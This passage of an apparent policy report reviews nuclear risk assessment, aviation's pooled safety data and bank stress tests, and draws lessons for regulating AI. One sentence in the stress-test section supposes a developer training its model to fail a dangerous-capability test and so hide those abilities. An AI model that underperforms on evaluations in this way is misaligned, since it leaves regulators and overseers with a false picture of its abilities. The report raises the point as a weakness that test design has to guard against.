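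Palladino replied that nobody can state uncertainty exactly for events this rare, and that demanding it was "a form of bottom line fallacy". This did not address Asselstine's objection, which was that the commission should base its decision on the whole uncertainty range rather than its middle. The Lewis panel had made much the same complaint about Rasmussen's study.

### Five plants and published ranges

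The NRC's next large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known by its report number, NUREG-1150, gave much more attention to uncertainty than the Reactor Safety Study had. It covered five plants and replaced the earlier study as the agency's main assessment of reactor risk.

For many steps late in an accident no failure records existed, so the analysts turned to formal expert elicitation. They trained outside experts to express beliefs as probabilities, gave them the available evidence, questioned them individually and averaged their answers. On some other issues the project's own staff served as the panel. The analysts then used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a range of core-damage frequencies and of harm to the public for each plant. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) contains part of the record of the questions put to the experts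 about events inside the reactor vessel and their answers. This record made the numbers easier to trace than those in Rasmussen's study, whose sources critics had struggled to find.

The NRC also took criticism more seriously. It issued two drafts of NUREG-1150, and Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, sent the commissioners a summary of the comments on both drafts and the staff's responses. A special review committee included Rasmussen and a representative of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body.

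Experts' ranges describe what they believe at the time, and experiments can make them out of date. In a common type of boiling-water reactor, with a Mark I containment, molten fuel could spread across the floor and melt through the steel liner. Analysts had ranked this as the most important cause of early containment failure. NRC-sponsored studies published in 1989 and 1993 concluded that, if water covered the floor, early failure this way was so unlikely as to be "physically unreasonable". Because the disagreement was about physics, the government could fund research to resolve it. Disagreements over what terrorists or rival states will do are harder to settle this way.

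The study had one large gap. The analysts estimated accidents caused by external events, such as earthquakes, for only two of the five plants.

### Every operator examines its own plant

Plant-by-plant studies in the early 1980s kept finding weaknesses specific to one site, often cheap to fix. The NRC, with five detailed models, could not find them all. In November 1988 its *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities*, better known as Generic Letter 88-20, therefore asked every operator to look for weaknesses in its own plants, under a rule that lets the agency demand information from licence holders.

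The NRC wanted each utility to use its own engineers as far as possible, so that they would learn from the exercise and change procedures and training accordingly. It accepted a full probabilistic risk assessment, IDCOR's method with corrections from NRC staff, or another method the staff approved. If an examination showed that a plant did not meet the regulations, the operator had to fix it whatever the cost. For improvements beyond the regulations, the NRC had to show that the benefit was substantial and worth the money.

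Operators submitted 75 examinations covering 108 reactors. Estimated core-damage frequencies varied widely. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* (Camp, Dingman and colleagues) traced the variation both to real differences between plants and to the analysts' modelling assumptions, so a low estimate could reflect a safer plant or more optimistic assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the calculations had no minimum standards and covered only the reactor core, not the used fuel in storage pools.

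The letter asked operators to find "vulnerabilities" but never defined the word. According to *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), a review by Sandia National Laboratories, operators reported vulnerabilities at only 20 per cent of plants. The word encouraged understatement, because no company likes to tell its regulator that it has a vulnerability. Most operators still listed improvements, and the engineering work produced changes.

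The 1988 letter covered internal flooding, such as from a burst pipe, but left out fires, earthquakes and outside floods. The NRC did not ask operators to assess these external hazards until 1991. Its 2002 overview, *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, makes clear that NRC reviewers did not validate or verify the operators' results.

### The regulator's own models

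The NRC now keeps a risk model for every US commercial reactor. St. Germain reports that NRC staff use these models to make regulatory decisions, judge the seriousness of inspection findings and study precursors, near misses in which part of a sequence leading to catastrophe occurred. The models let the NRC challenge an operator's risk estimate with its own. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because both draw on INPO's pooled equipment data, and an error in that data could distort both.

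NRC staff analyse a precursor by putting the real event into the plant's event tree and calculating the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose the two-pump plant from the start of this report needs emergency cooling and one pump fails to start. The chance that the other also fails is one in 100 if the pumps fail independently, but about one in nine if a tenth of failures share a cause. An incident that harmed nobody can show that a plant came within one failure of a serious accident, and the regulator can track such events over time. In its review of the 2004 fiscal year, the NRC found no statistically significant worsening across the industry.

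The NRC and EPRI have a written agreement to share research information and split costs when both need the same data, even if they want it for different purposes. Their database of fires at American plants is useful because plants do not have to report every fire, which leaves the NRC's own records incomplete. St. Germain advises analysts who need fire frequencies to use this EPRI database, which covers 1990 to 2009. Lewis and colleagues had named the 1975 study's treatment of fire as one of its weakest parts.

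Professional societies wrote a standard for reactor risk assessments, and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how an operator can show that its model is good enough for a particular decision. Operators do this partly through peer review, in which experts from outside the team that built the model compare it with the standard. Peer reviewers can catch poor methods and missing scenarios, but many come from the same industry and may overlook the same problems. The rules keep changing, and in 2023 NRC staff began reviewing a new version of the standard.

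Operators also had a commercial reason to invest in good models. Until 1995 the NRC had used risk results mainly to add requirements. That year it adopted a policy of also using the results to remove requirements that were shown to do little for safety. According to the NRC history, this made risk assessment more acceptable to the companies. It also gave them a reason to want low risk estimates, which increased the need for the standard and for the NRC's own models.

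### How safe is safe enough?

Safety goals give regulators a standard to compare risk estimates with. The NRC's expert advisory committee proposed trial goals in 1980, and the commission adopted a final policy in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC has taken the risk from other accidents to be about one in 2,000 a year, so the goal is about one in 2 million a year. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

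These goals are agency policy, not licence conditions. Because calculating deaths requires a full model of weather and evacuation, staff usually use a simpler benchmark, a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year.

### Predictions and accidents

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Not counting prototypes and minor fuel damage, three accidents have melted a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The table shows how well different predictions fit this record, assuming that accidents are independent and that every reactor has the same constant risk.

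| Predicted core melts per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32 per cent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 per cent |

Palladino's one in 10,000 fits well. Rasmussen's one in 20,000 looks somewhat optimistic, and both ends of Asselstine's range look wrong, since a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced far more accidents. These comparisons depend on what is counted, however. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with no Western-style containment, which American analysts never claimed to model, and excluding it leaves two accidents.

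American experience alone provides less evidence. No American core has melted since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the risk were one in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such a run would be below 2 per cent, so the highest estimates do not fit the plants as they have run since then. A clean record would be likely at one in 10,000 and more likely still at one in 100,000. Operating history can rule out a very bad estimate, but it takes decades to distinguish between lower estimates like these.

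### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site. The water disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators, either directly or by flooding the electrical equipment they fed. If each of those 12 had an independent one in 50 chance of failing, the odds of losing them all would be less than one in 100 billion billion. The 13th, an air-cooled generator on higher ground, kept two of the six reactors safe.

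The Fukushima accident was a station blackout, which Rasmussen's team had singled out 36 years earlier. Analysts had the right event tree, but they were wrong about how often a wave would start a blackout and disable the backups at the same time.

Before the Fukushima accident, evidence about the tsunami risk was split between different groups. Japanese government seismologists had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench offshore. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, used the warning to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company treated the figure as tentative and did not give it to the regulator until four days before the accident. A shared model would have given the regulator the figure years earlier, although the regulator would also have needed the will to act on it.

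American regulators had received warnings too. In 1979 the NRC's advisory committee asked for a study of whether a serious release from one reactor could stop staff from keeping neighbouring reactors safe. At Fukushima, explosions and radiation from one unit hampered work on the others. In 1989 the NRC had told operators of Mark I reactors, the type that melted down at Fukushima, that it would approve stronger vents for relieving containment pressure. It left operators of the similar Mark II type to consider improvements in their own examinations. After the accident, the NRC ordered reliable vents at both types, portable equipment for long power failures, and water-level instruments for the fuel pools that the Union of Concerned Scientists had complained about. It also made plants reassess their flood and earthquake hazards. NRC analysts built new event trees for long blackouts, including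 those caused by earthquakes.

The accident also exposed a weakness in the safety goals. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but about 150,000 people left their homes. Goals that count only deaths near the plant give almost no weight to such a disaster.

### What AI lacks

A nuclear plant runs for decades with similar pumps and valves, so a failure in 1998 is still useful evidence in 2010. INPO's database covers 140,000 key components, so each year of operation adds 140,000 component-years of experience. AI developers also collect data quickly, in some respects faster, because millions of people use their systems every day. But they replace their models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. It is also unclear what would count as a component of an AI model. Failure rates for the filters and monitors around a model would be easier to pool, if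 companies agreed on what counts as a failure.

The NRC could also expect operators to provide an examination when it asked for one, because they cannot run a reactor without a licence. AI developers in the United States need no such licence. American utilities mostly sold power in separate regions, so they lost few customers by telling each other about a faulty valve, while an accident at any plant threatened them all. AI companies also share the risk of a public backlash, but they compete for the same customers, and details of how a safeguard failed can help both rivals and attackers.

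Precursor analysis depends least on a long record because it starts from single incidents. Companies and governments could apply it to AI now, for example by asking what would have happened if the last working safeguard in a real misuse attempt had also failed. They would still need to agree on an event tree that includes the incident, and the NRC spent years building such trees before it could estimate how close a plant had come to core damage.

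## Pooled safety data in aviation

Airlines and the US government collect accident precursors on a much larger scale than the nuclear industry. Every flight produces data, and pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. Three linked arrangements turn this material into safety measures. NASA collects confidential reports, a joint government and industry team ranks types of accident and chooses measures against them, and a non-profit company holds the airlines' flight data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in all three. It both regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control, so some of the warnings concern its own work.

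### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the inquiry into this crash.

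The FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in April 1975 and handed the collection of reports to NASA that August. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says this was because people would report more if a third party kept their names from the regulator. Anyone who works in aviation can report a hazard or a mistake, such as a near collision or a misread instruction. The reporter's name goes on a separate strip, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. Its analysts send out urgent warnings, combine reports of the same event and add them to a public database.

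The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the incident to NASA within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not apply if the incident involves a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit for the job. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

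Airlines run a similar scheme for their own employees, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report. The rules on which cases to exclude proved hard to apply. In 2006 the programme accepted a case in which a contract mechanic had died in an accident in El Paso, Texas. An FAA inspector complained, which led to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009). According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the auditors wanted clearer exclusions and told the FAA to remind employees that the programme was not an amnesty.

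Voluntary reports are good for finding scenarios but poor for estimating how often they occur, because people report only what they notice and choose to write down. To estimate frequencies, analysts need data recorded automatically on every flight.

### Flight data held by MITRE

The FAA and the industry began pooling such data in 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. Airlines contribute their employees' reports and the digital records from their aircraft, and the FAA adds radar data. HSToday reported that by September 2020 the programme included 41 airlines, which by the FAA's count accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations. It now has data from more than 32 million flights.

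No airline wants its competitors or its regulator to see these records, so MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, holds them. DOT Office of Inspector General (2013) describes MITRE as a "trusted data steward", which may use the data only as a joint executive board directs. MITRE removes identifying details and gives participants combined results, so an airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry. FAA inspectors had only limited access to the confidential data in 2013. Accident investigators need the board's approval, and they may ask only about specific accidents. MITRE credits the programme with new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and better crew training.

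### Ranking accidents by planeload

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides which dangers to tackle first. After two major crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed CAST to meet it. Its analysts worked through past accidents step by step, noting what had gone wrong and what might have prevented them. They scored possible measures by how much risk each would remove and how practical it was. Airlines adopted the chosen measures voluntarily.

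The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, which add up to 13.9 planeloads, and sorts them into 14 types, including loss of control and flying into terrain. The unit is useful for estimating a passenger's chance of dying but gives a small commuter plane the same weight as a jumbo jet. A ranking of past accidents also omits whatever has not happened yet. Midair collision is not among the 14 types, though a midair collision in January 2025 was the deadliest US air accident in more than 23 years. CAST now also uses voluntary reports and pooled data to look for risks that have not yet caused an accident.

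### How much did the programmes help?

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". These causes are hard to separate. For example, CAST recommended equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead, and the FAA also made it compulsory.

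Flying was already becoming safer before CAST existed. Flight Safety Foundation figures put the worldwide risk of death at one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 2.7 million in the following decade. If American risk had halved from 1998 to 2008, roughly in line with that trend, it would have ended the decade about three times higher than it did. CAST may well account for some of the difference, but the American and worldwide figures measure slightly different things, and fatal crashes are so rare that one more or fewer can noticeably change the result. ASIAS explains almost none of the fall in American risk, because it started only in 2007, with a few airlines.

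### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Pooled data help least with a new design, which has no operating record. The regulator has to depend on the manufacturer's own risk analysis. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. Boeing judged a false activation manageable because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds.

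Investigators for a House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the FAA. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, also found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the software activated, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, including a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. This was a common-cause failure, because one bad sensor caused both the nose-down push and the alarms that distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

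The FAA was poorly placed to challenge the assumption. It had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, and some of its own specialists did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development.

Warnings also came after the aircraft entered service. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault, switched off the motors that moved the tail and landed safely. Their written report mentioned neither the stall warning nor the switched-off motors. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed, killing 189 people. That December the FAA used a risk model to estimate that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had no threshold that forced it to ground the fleet, and it allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second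 aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to a runway. The NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The helicopter was above that maximum. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see airliners and keep clear of them. The crew said they had the jet in sight, but the investigators concluded that they had never positively identified it.

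The table shows what different records contained about encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | 33 close calls, 1988–2024 | Anyone |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Collision alarms recorded on airliners | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 instructions to take evasive action, 2021–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
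| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Radar tracks of flights on two helicopter routes | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were not near disasters. Many pilots may have seen the other aircraft and kept a safe distance, which radar data do not record. But in 85 of the encounters, or about 26 a year, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. An event tree can use that rate as its starting frequency. If every remaining safeguard failed in one such encounter in 1,000, a collision would happen about once in 38 years, and if they all failed in one in 100, about once in four years. Nobody knew the true fraction, but even one collision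 in 38 years would be alarming for a single airport.

The FAA already had software that picked out risky encounters from radar data. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the accident. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a close pass was often within the rules if a pilot had agreed to keep clear. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" and did not routinely combine the encounters to see where they clustered.

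The airport even looked fairly safe by one common measure. Pilots there received 13.9 automatic instructions to take evasive action per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. However, the equipment does not give these instructions to an airliner descending below 900 feet, where there would be too many false alarms, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk further up and down the river, but their main indicator could not detect it where the two aircraft met.

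The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and its own database held no reports of near misses in the area. Defense Department policy required the Army to have a programme for checking its helicopters' flight data, but it had none because nobody had funded it. Radar later showed that 49 per cent of helicopter flights on this stretch of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

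A group of controllers at the airport had also proposed moving or closing this part of the route after a near miss in 2013. FAA managers did not adopt the idea, and group members recalled getting little explanation. The group then asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused, saying "hotspots" were for hazards on the ground. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

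The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor. Wider access to the data would have helped the airline and the Army, but the FAA's air traffic organisation already had most of the evidence.

The FAA removed this section of the route from its charts within two months of the collision. The NTSB also recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved. In May 2026 the FAA's administrator reported progress on 19 of the 35 recommendations addressed to the agency (Eno Center for Transportation, *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*, 2026). *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reported that Congress was still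 deadlocked at the end of July over legislation to enforce the recommendations.

### What AI could borrow

AI companies, like airlines, might share more with a neutral body than with a regulator or a rival. Such a body could collect records of misuse attempts and failed safeguards, remove the names and report the patterns to everyone. Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. ASIAS has 45 airlines, many of which fly the same types of aircraft, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of a failure could easily reveal whose model it was. The body would therefore need strict limits on who sees the details, with an exception for investigators after a serious accident. It should also collect data from government agencies that use AI, including the armed forces, so that their records aren't missing, as the Army's were.

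Immunity could protect an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake, but it should not protect a company that withholds a bad test result. The exclusion for crimes would need to be narrower for AI and should cover only crimes by the person or company making the report, because many useful reports would describe a customer's attempt to commit a crime.

A duty to act on warnings is the hardest part to copy, because aviation has only a weak version. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, but the department can decline to follow it. The Washington controllers had no right to an answer. An AI scheme could give that right to anyone who reports a serious hazard, and name the official who must reply. It could also set a trigger in advance, such as a certain number of similar safeguard failures in a month, after which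 a company must fix the problem or restrict the model.

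## Bank stress tests and their use for AI shocks

Bank supervisors have a set threshold for requiring action, which aviation lacked before the Potomac collision. In a stress test, they model a hypothetical severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and compare its remaining capital with a fixed minimum. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. A bank that would fall below the minimum must raise more capital.

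Supervisors rarely estimate the probability of the recession in a stress test, so the test covers only two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions: what can happen, and what the consequences would be. Stress tests are therefore closer to deterministic safety analysis than to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### Nineteen banks in ten weeks

By early 2009 investors doubted that the largest American banks were solvent, and could not tell which had the worst loans. Between late February and 7 May, the Federal Reserve and other federal supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes the method and results.

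The supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. The baseline followed the consensus forecast. The "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession, in which house prices fell 22 per cent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010. Each bank estimated its own losses and income under both. As a guide, the supervisors supplied ranges of loss rates, such as 18 to 20 per cent on credit cards in the more adverse scenario. A bank could depart from these if it had evidence about its own loans. Five firms with large trading businesses also estimated their losses if the market shocks of late 2008 happened again.

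The supervisors then reviewed the banks' figures, compared them with their own benchmarks and set the final numbers. Credit-card losses came out at 22.5 per cent, above the guide range, and commercial property losses at 8.5 per cent, just below the guide range of 9 to 12 per cent. Loss rates on first mortgages varied from 3.4 per cent at one bank to almost 12 per cent at another, so a single industry-wide rate would have misjudged both.

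The 19 banks stood to lose a total of $599 billion over the two years. The loss rate on their loans, 9.1 per cent, was higher than American commercial banks had suffered in the 1930s.

Bank of America shows how a loss became a shortfall. It started with $74.5 billion of common equity, the most reliable form of capital. The supervisors estimated its losses at $136.6 billion, but it had already recognised $13.3 billion of these when it took over other firms. By coincidence, it also had $74.5 billion of expected income and other resources to set against them. In billions of dollars, that leaves

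74.5 − (136.6 − 13.3) + 74.5 = 25.7.

The supervisors wanted the bank to have common equity of at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or $65.4 billion. On this simple calculation the bank was about $40 billion short. After also allowing for taxes, dividends on preferred shares and assets returning to the balance sheet, the supervisors put the shortfall at $46.5 billion.

Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital, by $185 billion in all. By the time the results came out, they had covered $110 billion of this through asset sales, share conversions and better earnings than expected, which left about $75 billion to raise. They had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. Nine succeeded, and GMAC, a car-finance company, needed more public money.

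Supervisors normally keep such findings confidential. This time they published each bank's losses and shortfall, because they thought openness would restore confidence. Private investors put in new capital. But the Treasury had also promised to supply whatever a bank couldn't raise, and without that promise disclosure might have caused panic. Publication alone does not make a test credible. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Both big Irish banks passed, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November.

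The American adverse scenario was also milder than the actual outcome for unemployment, which averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, compared with 8.9 per cent in the scenario. House prices, however, fell far less than the scenario's 22 per cent.

### Two models of the same recession

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests a regular requirement. Each year the Fed publishes a scenario with quarterly paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Large banks send the Fed detailed records of their loans and securities, which it runs through its own models. The largest banks also run the same scenario through their own models.

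The Fed's estimate has more force than the other result because, since 2020, it has determined a bank's stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital based mainly on how far the bank's capital ratio falls in the test. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) found that large banks would lose more than $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points but stay above the minimum.

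Using two models gives little protection against a badly chosen scenario, because both models start from that scenario. In 2022 the Fed's severe scenario kept short-term interest rates near zero. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank was not yet part of the annual test, but the 2022 scenario would not have exposed its weakness.

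### Should banks see the supervisor's model?

For years the Fed published descriptions of its models and sample loss rates, but not enough detail for a bank to reproduce its own stress test result. The main argument for secrecy is that banks would exploit a published model. If, for example, the model puts losses on some type of business loan at 5 per cent when the true figure in a recession would be 12 per cent, a bank that knows this can move $20 billion into such loans and end up with $1.4 billion too little capital. If ten banks do this, the same modelling error leaves the system $14 billion short.

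But a secret model can contain the same error, and outsiders have no chance to find it. A bank whose requirement jumps from one year to the next can't tell whether its loans have become riskier or the Fed has changed an equation. The banks also had a legal argument. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade body, wrote in a joint letter that openness and public comment were critical to the Fed's compliance with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules.

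In December 2024 bank associations sued over the secrecy. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to open its models and scenarios to public comment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Governor Michael Barr, the only dissenter, expected the changes to produce "overly optimistic projections". According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, take comments for at least 30 days and issue final versions by 15 February. The Fed also proposed to base the test on banks' balance sheets at 30 September, so that banks could not rearrange their books for the test after seeing the draft.

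In February the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep existing capital buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate the next ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this an example of the stagnation he had predicted, since banks would hold capital against outdated risks. One delay during a change of rules is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, but it shows that consultation can slow updates. A supervisor who has to consult on every major change will find it harder to respond to a new danger.

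The Fed's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed would seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍 (Bao) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. This should make it harder to tailor a portfolio to the test.

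Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with the test and use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test and have less reason to contest it, which would reduce the conflict over secrecy. But the test would become only advisory, because its results would no longer automatically affect banks' capital requirements. AI regulators would also have to choose whether test results should have automatic consequences. A developer that knew the exact questions in a government test for dangerous abilities could train its model to fail them, hiding those abilities.

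### When one bank brings down another

The American test estimates each bank's losses separately. But banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause losses that another bank's test leaves out.

Suppose there are three banks, with all amounts in billions. Bank A has assets of 100. It owes 80 to depositors, 6 to Bank B and 10 to other lenders, which leaves capital of 4. Bank B has capital of 5. Bank C has capital of 6 and has lent 5 to Bank B. In a recession, Bank A loses 5 and the other two lose 2 each. If each bank is tested separately, only Bank A fails.

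A's remaining assets are worth 95, but its administrators have to sell them in a hurry and get only 86.4. Depositors take the first 80. The other lenders are owed 16 and share the remaining 6.4, so they recover 40 per cent. B is owed 6 and loses 3.6, which is more than it has left, so it fails too. If B's lenders also recover 40 per cent, C loses 3 and survives.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
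| Capital before the recession | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Capital after its own losses | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss on a loan to a failed bank | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Capital after contagion | −1 | −0.6 | 1 |

C may still fail. If it owns 20 of the same bonds that A and B are selling off, a 6 per cent fall in the bonds' price costs it another 1.2, which is enough to make it fail. This last loss comes from a shared investment and doesn't require a loan between the banks.

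Network models do this calculation for a whole banking system. In the standard version, which the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001, the amount that bank i pays its creditors is

p_i = min(L_i, e_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j).

Here L_i is everything the bank owes, e_i is the value of its assets outside the network, and a_ji is the share of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. The bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise pays out everything it has. Since each payment depends on the others, the calculation starts with every bank paying in full, reduces the payments of those that cannot, and repeats until the payments stop changing.

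In this basic model, a failure passes losses on without adding to them. A's assets fall short of its debts by only 1, so its creditors would lose 1 in total and B would easily survive. The second failure in the example comes from the hurried sale. Modellers therefore have to add the costs of bankruptcy and falling prices to the model, and these are much harder to measure than debts. They also need to know who owes what to whom. Each bank knows its own debts and loans, but only an authority that can collect these records from all the banks can map the whole network.

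System-wide exercises address a different unknown, how firms will behave. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses the same market shock. The firms told the Bank what they would sell and whom they would stop lending to. The Bank added up the answers, worked out the effect on markets, and asked the firms to respond again. It found that some funds were relying on loans that banks did not expect to make, which no firm could have discovered from its own stress test. However, a manager's answer in such an exercise may differ from what the firm would do in a panic.

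### AI in the regulators' scenarios

In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed regulators to run similar tests for AI. The committee took 84 written submissions and corresponded with six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Its January 2026 report urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to abandon a "wait and see" approach. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted tests of market shocks set off by automated systems.

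FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* explained that one of the committee's concerns was herd behaviour, in which many firms' AI systems make the same trade at once. If 20 trading firms each sell heavily on one day in 20 and decide independently, five or more will sell together on about one day in 390. If all 20 follow the same AI model, they will all sell together on one day in 20. Testing each firm alone would not reveal the difference, because each still sells heavily on one day in 20. A system-wide exercise could measure herding by AI systems better than it can measure human panic, because firms could run their trading software on the simulated shock and report what it did.

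The committee also worried about dependence on a few American technology companies. A network model can include a shared supplier as a point connected to all its customers, but this requires data on which bank uses which supplier, for what, and how quickly it could switch. That information is split between banks, which know their own contracts, and the supplier, which knows how many customers share the same underlying system. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* lists a recommendation that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight. The European Union had already designated 19 technology suppliers under a similar law in November 2025.

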